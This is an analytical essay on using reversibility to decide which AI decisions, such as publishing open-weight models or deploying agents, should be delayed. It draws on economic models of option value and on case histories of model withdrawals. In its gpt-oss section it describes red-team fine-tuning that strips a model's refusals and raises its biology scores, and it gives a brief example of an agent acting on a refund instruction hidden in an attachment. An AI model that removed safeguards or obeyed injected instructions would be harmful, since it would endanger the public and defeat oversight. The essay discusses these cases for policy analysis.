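# Reversibility as the test for which AI decisions to slow down

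## What is being proposed, and what does "reversible" mean?

Companies and public bodies make many decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) that affect people who had no say in them. For example, a developer publishes a new model, or a welfare office starts screening applications with a program it bought. Governments can let such decisions go ahead and correct the ones that turn out badly, or they can impose a delay so that regulators, researchers and the public can examine the plan before anyone carries it out. Delay holds up useful things along with harmful ones, so governments need a way to choose which decisions should wait.

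One proposal is that society should delay only irreversible AI decisions, meaning those that nobody can undo, and let the rest proceed, correcting them later if necessary. The usual examples of decisions that should wait are publishing a model's weights (the trained numbers that make the model work) and deploying autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) on a large scale.

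Under the strong form of the rule, a decision must wait if nobody can undo it, but not otherwise, however large or unpopular it is. The exemption for reversible decisions is the controversial part, because it stops regulators from delaying a reversible plan that simply looks dangerous. Under the weak form, a decision gets more scrutiny the harder it is to undo. Regulators can still delay a reversible plan if the likely harm is bad enough, and approve an irreversible one without delay if it hardly matters.

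The two forms also differ in what happens when an official wrongly classes a decision as reversible. The strong form requires a yes or a no, so the decision gets no waiting period at all. Under the weak form, it gets some scrutiny, but less than it should.

The case for any such filter starts with the slowness of public deliberation. To consider a proposal properly, a regulator with limited staff has to gather evidence, hear the people affected and give reasons. Suppose it can do this for twenty proposals a year and four hundred arrive. If they all queue, the last one waits about twenty years. If the regulator hurries, it examines none of them well. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for software that checks what companies' AI agents are about to do, addresses a smaller version of this problem. In its account, when a policy sends too many low-risk cases to human reviewers, teams may bypass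 the check or approve everything mechanically. A legislature can run out of attention in much the same way.

One reason to sort decisions this way is that reversibility "converts an error into a cost", as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automating software security, puts it. Undoing a bad decision takes resources but teaches something, whereas the losses from one that can't be undone continue. Economists add that holding back has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) builds a model of AI-like technologies around this idea. Another reason is the hope that reversibility is easier to judge than harm. Predicting harm requires knowing what a new technology will do, while judging reversibility may seem to require only knowing who can switch it off. Much of the rule's appeal depends on this hope, which is the part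 most open to doubt.

### The decisions at issue

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a model's weights as numerical parameters that determine how it prioritises different parts of its input, and therefore how it behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A hosted model runs on servers owned by its provider or by a contracted cloud company. Users send it requests and receive answers, but never have a copy of the model.

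*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a provider can still do after release if it hosts the model itself: monitor usage, limit how many requests a customer makes, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a copy that somebody has downloaded. The new holder can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on, and the developer may not know. Some arrangements fall in between, such as access for vetted researchers only, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public.

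An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by working through the steps itself, using tools such as an e-mail account, a database or a payment service. How much freedom to give it is a separate question from how capable it is. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that can run a whole data-processing workflow. The organisation deploys it at a level where a person monitors the outcomes, approves consequential actions and can step in. The organisation can move the agent down a level later if conditions change. Agents can also act on instructions that nobody in charge gave. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an agent in a public office's grievance system receives an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees and cannot tell that it came from an attachment rather than from the responsible official.

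### Two kinds of door

The distinction behind the rule comes from business. In his letter to shareholders for 2015, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called decisions that are "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible" one-way doors, or Type 1 decisions, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016). He thought a company should take these slowly and after consultation, since it can't go back if it dislikes the result. Most decisions, he wrote in a passage that the blog Farnam Street reproduces, are two-way doors, and he wanted individuals or small groups with good judgement to take those quickly.

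Bezos was mainly complaining about slowness. He thought large organisations drift into using the heavy process for every decision, and so experiment too little and invent less. He mentioned the opposite mistake only in a wry aside, saying that companies that habitually make Type 1 decisions with the light process "go extinct before they get large" (quoted in Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett's?*). Amazon's letter the following year repeated the advice against using a single process for all decisions.

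Bezos's one-way doors had to be consequential as well as irreversible, but the strong form of the AI rule requires only irreversibility. Read literally, it would delay the publication of a tiny open-weight model that recognises handwritten digits. Amazon also made its own decisions, bore the losses from bad ones, and held any power to reverse them. When a developer releases a model, strangers may bear the harm, and the power to undo the release may lie with somebody else or with no one. Bezos's aside about extinction is reassuring only for a market, which can lose its reckless firms and carry on with the others, whereas a society that takes its one-way decisions too lightly has no competitors to replace it.

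### Who holds the rule for AI

It is hard to find anyone who holds the strong form in full. The closest example is a rule for single actions by agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a system that labels each class of action as reversible or irreversible. Reversible actions within budget run without approval, while irreversible ones, such as making a payment, serving a notice on someone or deleting a record, go to a reviewer first. This is the strong form on a very small scale, although the budget limit adds a second test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses a version of the weak form. It ranks reversibility as the most important of five criteria for how far to automate an action, ahead of the severity of a mistake, the time available for review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can shape the inputs.

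The central claim of *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) is that AI safety should aim to keep irreversible power behind layers of technical and procedural thresholds, so that no single failure can trigger an irreversible harm. Accepting this means accepting the first half of the strong form, that irreversible decisions should wait. The second half, that everything else should go ahead, needs a separate argument.

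Writers on open-weight models mostly hold the weak form. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the developer's choice of release channel matters especially because nobody can revoke an open-weight release. It describes staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps and watches what happens at each one. But irreversibility rarely determines which models may be released. MAIAM would keep the weights of the most capable systems closed and allow openness in its two lower tiers. Nobody can recall a small model's weights either, so capability decides which models may be released, and irreversibility explains why the decision matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes open-weight releases as irreversible, and one approach it offers policymakers is to assess marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing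 tools allow.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, might seem a likelier candidate. He argues for defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without handing more power to central authorities. His essay *My techno-optimism* has one section on the very high costs of delaying technology and another on why AI deserves unique care. Its sequel, *d/acc* (2025), says the costs of any delay are "hard to overstate", then takes up the objection he found most compelling, that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is only a few years off, speeding up protective technologies won't be enough to keep the world out of an irreversible trap.

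Buterin's reply begins with legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. One way would be to build industrial AI hardware that stops unless three international bodies sign off on it every week. He shares the rule's two worries, about delay and about traps with no way out, but he doesn't sort decisions by whether someone could undo them. His pause would stop harmless uses of those machines along with the dangerous ones. In February 2026, ForkLog reported, he did object to a developer's plan for an agent that would earn its own living, improve itself and replicate, and he warned of an irreversible outcome once AI becomes powerful enough, but he was objecting to one project, which doesn't amount to a policy on delay.

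Others use the same vocabulary for different purposes. Anthropic applies it to an AI's own conduct, asking its Claude models to avoid irreversible actions and to treat unrecoverable situations as worse than bad but recoverable ones. In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China postpone superintelligence until 2040 while "keeping the whole thing reversible". Reversibility is the aim of that very broad slowdown, whereas the strong form uses it to limit which decisions are delayed.

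In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) accepts that the unintended consequences of new technologies are often hard to reverse, but he opposes a general pause because it would also hold back uses such as cancer detection and aids for disabled people. He recommends small experiments that find harms while they can still be limited, and changes to institutions and infrastructure that make AI adoption more reversible. On this view, reversibility is partly something people can build, and a regulator who only asks whether a decision is reversible now may overlook an inexpensive change that would make it so.

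### Decision, situation, effects

"Reversible" covers at least three different things, though all of these writers use it as if its meaning were plain. An ordinary office accident shows how they differ. A payroll clerk means to send a salary list to her manager but sends it to the whole company. Ten minutes later she notices and recalls the message.

Suppose an employee mistakenly lets everyone open a list of salaries, then withdraws the permission. She has reversed the decision but only partly restored the situation, because two colleagues had already saved the file and one had forwarded it to a friend at another firm. The company can delete the copies on its own machines, but not the friend's. She can't reverse the effects at all. People now know what their colleagues earn, and one of them is writing a letter of resignation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the same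 point about AI agents, calling reversibility "a judgement about the world, not the database", since somebody has still read the recalled e-mail.

If nobody had opened the message in those ten minutes, the recall would have put everything back. So whether a decision is reversible can depend on what other people do before anyone tries to reverse it, and when she pressed the button, the clerk could not have known what they would do.

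The three senses also apply to AI. A provider that withdraws a hosted model reverses the decision to offer it. Withdrawal alone doesn't restore the earlier situation, because customers have rebuilt their work around the model and competitors have launched their own in response. The effects include whatever people did with the model's answers while it was available.

The rule's effect depends on which sense of "reversible" it adopts. If a decision counted as reversible whenever someone could withdraw the permission, nearly everything would pass, even the publication of weights, since the developer can always take down the download page. The strong form would then delay almost nothing. If a decision counted as reversible only when someone could restore every effect, almost nothing would pass, because even a routine pilot project uses up people's time. A workable definition has to fall between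 these. Here, a decision is reversible if people can withdraw the permission, restore the earlier situation and undo the effects, all at bearable cost and in useful time. A decision is hard to recall if they can do these things in principle, but only slowly, partly or at high cost. Whether a decision counts as reversible will often depend on the words "bearable" and "useful", which two reasonable officials may apply differently.

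To apply the definition, an official needs to ask how much of the earlier state can be restored, what restoring it would cost, how long it would take, and who has the power to do it. The share restored can be high in one sense and zero in another, as with the salary list. Cost often grows with dependence, which means that users, firms or agencies rely on a system so much that withdrawing it is expensive, though still technically possible.

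The time needed to reverse a mistake is hard to measure because it includes the time taken to notice it. *Separating Capability from Permission* justifies its agent's freedom partly by arguing that the agent's repairs are reversible, but it also warns that one of those repairs, a job that reprocesses old data, can damage other systems' data and silently lower its quality. An engineer might need an hour to undo such a job but three months to discover that it had gone wrong, so an assessment that counted only the hour would understate how long the reversal takes.

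*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that every tool with a reversible effect have a named compensating action, an operation that cancels the first one. An automatic safeguard could then trigger it immediately, without waiting for staff to handle a request. With a hosted model, the power to reverse a decision belongs to the provider, who may be earning money from the thing it would have to switch off. With an open-weight model, each person with a copy has that power separately.

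## Why would irreversibility be a reason to wait?

An irreversible decision may still be a good one, so irreversibility alone does not show that a regulator should delay it. The argument that irreversibility is a reason to wait comes from environmental economics, where economists asked when a government should let people develop wild land that nobody could restore. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that uncertainty about the damage would generally justify restricting development to some extent, even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

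### What waiting is worth

Suppose a council can flood a valley to make a reservoir worth 100 to the region. Left as it is, the valley is equally likely to be worth 20 or 160, depending on whether its plants prove useful in medicine. If the council has to decide without knowing which, building is better, since 100 is more than the valley's average value of 90. But if botanists will settle the question within five years, the council can wait, then build if the valley is worth 20 and leave it alone if it is worth 160, which gives an average of 130. Waiting is therefore worth 30 more than building at once, minus whatever the region loses by going without a reservoir for five years.

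That gain of 30 is the option value. Many economists call it quasi-option value, because "option value" already had another meaning related to people's dislike of risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the gain requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. If the council already knew what the valley was worth, it would learn nothing by waiting. If it could drain the reservoir and get the valley back, it would build now and drain later if necessary. And if no botanists were coming, the council would lose five years of water by waiting and then face the same choice it has today.

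Arrow, Fisher and Henry worked with simple cases, in which the government either develops the land or doesn't, or in which the benefits rise in a straight line with the area developed. In 1980 Larry Epstein showed that the result does not hold in general once people can choose how much to commit. For example, a town might pump its drinking water from an underground store that never refills, so pumping is irreversible. If the town will learn next year what share of any water it saves will turn salty, it can then divide the remaining water sensibly between the years. Without that knowledge, it would have to keep a large reserve in case the worst happened. If the townspeople dislike shortages strongly enough, the prospect of learning leads them to pump more now.

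Epstein also gave a sufficient condition for deciding whether the prospect of learning favours holding back in a particular problem. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* applies his condition more widely and argues that the case for holding back survives more often than economists had recognised. That case fails when people strongly prefer steady consumption over time, as in the town, and holds when information is worth more to someone who has kept more choices open. The valley meets that condition because the botanists' findings are useless to a council that has already built. In the town, news about the salt matters most when little water is left, so the condition isn't met.

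AI may fail the condition for a different reason. The botanists would have reported whether or not the council built anything, but some harms of AI may appear only when people use it. A society that kept all its choices open would then have no new information to guide its decision.

### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models this possibility with two periods and a single planner acting for society. In each period the planner chooses how much AI to adopt, from none to full adoption, and x is the share it adopts in the first period. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and then full adoption also does damage d per period, where d is larger than b. Partial adoption brings a proportional share of both. The planner values second-period results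 less than immediate ones, so it multiplies them by a discount factor δ, a number below 1.

If the technology is harmful, the planner notices by the end of the first period with probability x. Full adoption therefore always reveals a harm, and zero adoption reveals nothing. Finding out about harms by using a technology is called learning by doing. Seeing no harm is mildly reassuring. A planner who starts with μ = 0.3, adopts half and notices nothing lowers its estimate to about 0.18.

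Suppose first that adoption is reversible, so that the planner can abandon the technology in the second period if it notices harm. As long as it would go ahead fully after noticing nothing, its expected value is

δ(b − μd) + [b − μd + δμ(d − b)]x

The part before the square bracket is what the planner would expect if it adopted nothing at first and then everything, with no new information. The bracket is what early adoption adds. It includes the immediate expected payoff, b − μd, and the chance of discovering a harm in time to avoid a second-period loss of d − b. Since the value changes in a straight line with x, the best choice is all or nothing, and full adoption pays as long as

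μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

If adoption is irreversible, the planner can't adopt less in the second period than in the first. This lowers the expected value by δμ(d − b)x², which is the probability μx of discovering a harm times the net loss (d − b)x on adoption the planner can no longer withdraw, discounted by δ. Because the loss grows with the square of adoption, it is small for small trials. A planner who adopts a tenth of the possible amount has a one-in-ten chance of noticing a harm if there is one, and would be unable to withdraw only that tenth.

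Full adoption is now best only while

μ ≤ b / ((1 + δ)d − δb)

Above that limit the planner does best to adopt a part, namely

x = [b − μd + δμ(d − b)] / [2δμ(d − b)]

With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt only if μ were below one third, where the expected damage equals the benefit. With learning by doing and reversible adoption, the limit for full adoption rises to about 0.49, because the planner accepts an expected loss at first in order to learn. With irreversible adoption, the limit falls to about 0.21. At μ = 0.3, then, the best first step is full adoption if it is reversible and about 59% if it isn't. In the irreversible case, partial adoption is still best up to about μ = 0.375, where the best first step is about 41%, and above that the planner should adopt nothing.

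These formulas follow from the assumptions in Gans's manuscript, but the manuscript prints some of them differently, apparently by mistake. It has d − δb in the denominator of the reversible limit, which would raise the limit in the example to 0.90. At that probability, full adoption would lose about 1.6 on average. A slip in the numerator of the partial-adoption formula would change 59% to 77%. In the manuscript, partial adoption also continues up to μ = 0.42, although adopting nothing is better above 0.375. These differences don't change the argument, and the abstract of the published version (Gans 2025, *Economic Policy*) has the same conclusions as the manuscript.

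Under the model, not every reversible decision should proceed. "Reversible" here means that the planner can abandon adoption later but cannot undo the damage already done. At μ = 0.6, full adoption in the example loses 0.44 on average because of the damage in the first period. Worse damage lowers the limit for reversible adoption. If d were 10 instead of 3, the limit would drop from 0.49 to 0.17. A regulator that exempted everything it could later switch off would therefore allow some adoption that should not proceed under the model.

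The case for early adoption also depends on how quickly harm becomes visible, and Gans assumes that full adoption always exposes it within one period. If it did so only half the time, the limit for reversible adoption would fall from 0.49 to about 0.40. In a commentary on AI regulation, Gans notes that leaded petrol caused lead poisoning and the refrigerant Freon depleted the ozone layer before governments banned them. Long delays like these are a reason for more caution than the model implies. The model also leaves out false alarms and harm so great that the planner gets no second choice.

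Gans models firms, users and many governments as a single planner. He points out that countries can learn from each other's adoption, so each tends to experiment too little. He sets aside the possibility that AI will concentrate economic or political power because he doubts that a laboratory or market trial would settle that question.

### When time reveals the harm

Gans compares learning by doing with what he calls lab learning, in which researchers can detect a harm before anyone adopts the technology widely. Lab learning is a form of learning by waiting, or finding out about harms through time and research. The probability of detection no longer depends on x. The table gives the planner's expected value in the same example at μ = 0.3, assuming a laboratory would detect a harm half the time.

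| First-period adoption | Use reveals harm, reversible | Use reveals harm, irreversible | Laboratory reveals harm, reversible | Laboratory reveals harm, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 59% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| All | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

Complete delay is best only when adoption is irreversible and a laboratory can find the harm. In this example, the laboratory needs only about a 19% chance of detecting the harm for delay to beat full adoption. When only use reveals the harm, complete delay is the worst choice in the table, even if adoption is irreversible, because the planner gives up the first period's benefits, learns nothing, and faces the same gamble one period later.

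So it matters which harms a laboratory can find. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when the process under study behaves the same way outside, as with drugs or building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology. Generative AI, for instance, might discourage students by making their assessments harder to run but also give them new ways to learn, and a short trial might show only one of these effects. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless until millions of people change their behaviour because of it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the summary of the article on Economic Policy's website, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to assess without deployment.

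Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume the opposite, that society learns simply as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have serious harmful uses. If it does, the sectors that can switch back do so at once, while the others continue to suffer damage. Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but becomes more optimistic with each year that passes without one.

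In a slightly simplified form, a sector should adopt the new technology when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Here Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, g_N and g_O are the rates at which the two technologies improve, and ρ is society's yearly discount rate. D is the damage after a disaster as a multiple of the new technology's output. μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, as in Gans's model, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive. η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The left side is the extra output the sector gets now, and the right side is the yearly risk of getting stuck, multiplied by the lasting loss.

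If switching back is certainly possible, η is zero and the right side disappears. The sector should then adopt as soon as the new technology is better, however severe the disaster might be. This strong form of the rule holds here because society notices the disaster immediately and the sectors that can leave suffer no damage. In Gans's model, the planner suffers a period of damage before switching back, so probability and severity still matter for reversible adoption.

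Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the possible delays with a numerical example. They assume that the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, that a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and that half the sectors that had adopted the new technology would be unable to switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the best plan takes about 40 years to extend the new technology to every sector. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, it takes almost 60. By their formula, about 29% of sectors would have adopted it after 30 years with the slower improvement, and 14% with the faster.

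In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because its greater capabilities also do more damage when people misuse them. Faster growth also raises the value of the distant future compared with the present, so a few years' delay matters less. The result reverses when the damage is smaller than what the new technology produces. They acknowledge that nobody knows most of these parameters well, so the 40 and 60 years illustrate the mechanism and are not a timetable for AI.

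Firms left to themselves would adopt too early, because each counts only the damage it bears itself. This is the economic reason to impose a delay rather than let developers choose one. In the model, a tax on using the technology in each sector can correct the problem, and the right tax rises with η and with the damage that falls on others. This graded tax is closer to the weak form of the rule than to a yes-or-no test. If separate taxes for every sector are impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-damage sectors choose freely and making high-damage ones wait until a set date. That part of the analysis assumes η is the same in every sector, so the policy sorts sectors by the severity of the damage.

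Acemoglu and Lensman's argument relies most on the assumption that people learn about a technology's dangers at the same rate whether nobody or everybody uses it. They defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely, but they accept that early adoption might teach more or add to the risk. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, welcomed an earlier version of the paper but said the case for going faster would be stronger if selective early adoption helped people learn, or if rival nations with worse values were developing the same technology.

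They also give two examples of harms that might be hard to reverse or control. One is a case of dependence, in which schools may be unable to withdraw language models after finding that the models harm learning. The other is disinformation, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

### When both do

A company that offers AI agents to more customers will learn from the extra use, and researchers will learn more about the agents in the meantime. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, models both kinds of learning. In the model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't scale back down. What it knows depends on the scale it has reached and how much time has passed. After a year at a small scale and a month at full scale, the firm may still not know about a side effect that only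 a year at full scale would reveal.

Their regulator may know less than the firm, and it doesn't know how the firm learns. It knows that the firm is more eager than society to take risks, because the firm captures a larger share of the gains or bears a smaller share of the harms, but it doesn't know how far their interests differ. The regulator looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across all these possibilities.

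Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit achieves this. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it controlled the technology, using only its own information, and makes that the cap. The firm can choose any speed up to the cap without paying a tax. The regulator updates the cap at each step as it learns, so good news can raise it and bad news can hold it where it is.

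The regulator can't guarantee a better result than its own plan would give, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The cap never does worse on average than that plan. The firm stays below the cap only if it has learned something discouraging or sees value in keeping a choice open. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so anything that makes it hold back gives society at least as much reason to hold back.

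If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon partway through. Under other policies, a firm might change its behaviour to influence the rules it will face later. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, recommended a fixed tax on risky research together with a hard limit on experimentation. It considered learning by doing but not learning through the passage of time.

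The guarantee holds despite the regulator's ignorance about the firm, but a regulator that badly underestimates the technology's danger will still set the cap too high. The model also has a single firm, a single measure of scale and a regulator that can enforce its cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them. In their June 2026 version, they also judge that the 2023 call for a pause in training the largest models was premature, partly because people had learned a great deal from scaling since then.

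Every increase in scale is irreversible in *Technology Speed Limits*, so the model doesn't help decide which decisions to exempt. It does give a reason to slow irreversible decisions down instead of stopping them altogether. A cap lets the firm produce some benefits and information while most of the possible scale remains uncommitted. Gans's 59% works the same way.

Waiting can be useful even when nobody learns anything. In an extension of their model, Koh and Sanguanmoo allow a harmful technology to become safe over time, as researchers find technical fixes or governments pass laws to deal with it. They assume this happens more slowly at larger scales, so slower scaling provides protection as well as information.

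In Gans's example, with μ = 0.3, irreversible adoption and learning only through use, the best partial adoption is worth 0.28 and complete delay 0.09. Suppose instead that engineers could reduce the damage before anyone adopted the technology, but only during a period of complete delay. Delay would then be the better choice if it reduced d from 3 to about 2.3 or lower.

### When irreversibility justifies a delay

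If a decision can't be reversed, it is valuable to know more before making it, but delay is worthwhile only if it provides that knowledge or reduces the harm. A regulator has good reason to hold back an irreversible decision when researchers can study the danger without deployment, or when engineers and legislators can prepare for it. If neither is possible, delay only postpones the same choice, so a regulator who thinks the harm is too likely to accept should refuse permission.

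When only use will reveal the danger, the best choice in the models is a limited trial. That is difficult with open-weight models, because a developer can't publish 59% of a model's weights. If waiting taught nothing and full release were the only alternative, release would be better, worth 0.19 in the example compared with 0.09 for delay. But the developer can host the model first, learn from its users, and publish the weights later. If what hosted use reveals also holds for the published model, the planner can learn from a reversible first step before committing. Hosted use may not reveal what strangers do after they remove the safety mechanisms, and a planner who has misjudged whether the first step is reversible will also choose the wrong amount of it. Before imposing a delay, a regulator should be able to say what it expects to know, or what protection it expects to have in place, by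 the time the delay ends.

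## Can an open-weight release be taken back?

Publishing a model's weights is the standard example of an AI decision that should wait because it is hard to reverse, and the record supports this. Developers have several times tried to withdraw a model after outsiders had begun downloading it. In each case below, some copies disappeared but others remained available.

### Why copying defeats recall

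In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight language model in two sizes. Based on the file sizes in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller one takes about 18 minutes to download on a 100-megabit connection, and the larger one about an hour and a half. Anyone who has the files can run the whole model without connecting to OpenAI. The company can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and people who prefer the flawed version will keep it.

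The developer also can't see what people do with a downloaded model and has no accounts to ban. Anthropic found that people had used its hosted Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, noted that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

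A recall would also have to get every copy deleted. Suppose 100 people have downloaded a model, the developer asks them all to delete it, and each independently has a 95% chance of complying. The chance that every copy is deleted is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Anyone who keeps the files can upload them again.

### Four attempts at withdrawal

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave to researchers who applied and were approved. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop found the model easy to get through several torrents. Meta's spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but defended the release strategy.

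On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, to remove copies of LLaMA, and Hugging Face complied. Two weeks later Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about a project that helped people download the model. GitHub applied the notice to the project and all its offshoots, 403 in total. Most of what GitHub removed was a script for downloading the weights, and the torrents still worked. By then a programmer had released llama.cpp, free software for running the model on ordinary computers.

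Meta released LLaMA only to approved researchers, but it gave them files they could pass on, so it could not reliably withdraw access later. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) reproduces a letter in which two US senators called the leak regrettable but predictable. They asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers instead. That would have let Meta withdraw access, though researchers would have had less freedom to study the model's internals.

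Microsoft's attempt in April 2024 was much faster. Its researchers released a language model, WizardLM-2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to test it for toxicity, its tendency to produce abusive or hateful text. By then several people had downloaded it and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. In an apology that Android Authority reprinted, the team explained that it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new process.

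By 16 April, the day of that apology, users were already maintaining a re-uploaded copy. One of them, xzuyn, repaired its documentation by pointing the dead links to archived pages (*Replace links with ones from Wayback Machine*). OctoAI, which ran models for paying customers, had put WizardLM-2 online just before Microsoft withdrew it, and still invited people to try it afterwards. The re-uploaded copy's Hugging Face page, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, has shown 9,808 downloads in a single month.

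Microsoft was in a weaker legal position than Meta. The re-uploaded copy carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute the files, so a copyright notice like Meta's would have had little basis. But Microsoft already required the test, so a short compulsory check before publication would have caught the mistake.

In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face pages, including the main download page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator. It gave no public explanation. Other users soon had a copy up on the same site. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's address stopped working until their developers changed the address, but people who had already saved the files could keep using them.

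More recently, in September 2025, Microsoft took down the code for its speech generator, VibeVoice, after finding that people had used it in ways the company had not intended. By then, some users were saving copies of other developers' models as a precaution. One Hugging Face account that does this listed 15 models on its *backups* page, including a component of VibeVoice and a Chinese model with 685 billion parameters. The account's owner has asked Hugging Face not to delete it. Hugging Face could still remove this collection, but not the copies that others have made from it.

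In these cases the developers took down their own copies or asked websites to remove other people's. That made the models somewhat harder to find, but outsiders still had them. A release stops being fully reversible once someone who won't delete the files has downloaded them, which for WizardLM-2 happened within a few hours.

### The gpt-oss postponement

The closest real case to the rule is gpt-oss, which OpenAI delayed, citing irreversibility as a reason. The company had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). On 11 July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a launch planned for the following week to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He did not know how long they would take. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post that Gizmodo reproduced. Aidan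 Clark, a senior OpenAI researcher, added that this model "can't be deprecated", meaning retired (The Decoder, 2025, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*).

OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, 25 days after the announcement. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a hosted model. No authority had required the delay, and OpenAI decided for itself when it had learned enough.

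Other developers had mostly reported how often their open-weight models refused dangerous requests, but an attacker can change a model after its release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, described how OpenAI tested the larger gpt-oss model by modifying it as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. They then trained versions of the model further, one in biology and another in hacking.

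The table gives the main results for these modified versions, from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's model card.

| Test | Comparison | Result for modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about stages of making a biological weapon | Experts score about 20% | Above the experts; the unmodified model scores about 0% because it refuses |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how in biology | Four-fifths of experts score 63% or less; the experts' most common answers score 80% | Between 63% and 80% |
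| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | The median expert scores 42% | Below the median expert |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | Four-fifths of experts score 36.4% or less | Below 36.4% |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | OpenAI's hosted model o3 | 3 percentage points below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks, without hints | Every model tested scores 0% | 0% |

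The first row shows that the model's training to refuse offers little protection after release. An attacker who removes it can raise the model's score from zero to above that of the experts. The extra training added much less in hacking, where the original model had not been refusing. That model failed mostly because of poor planning and poor use of tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. That might be practical when searching public code for flaws, but it would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

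OpenAI's threshold for withholding the weights was "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be under the threshold, and OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss was under it too. OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent in July while treating it as High in biology, so the company was willing to offer a hosted model at a capability level that it treated as a barrier to publishing weights.

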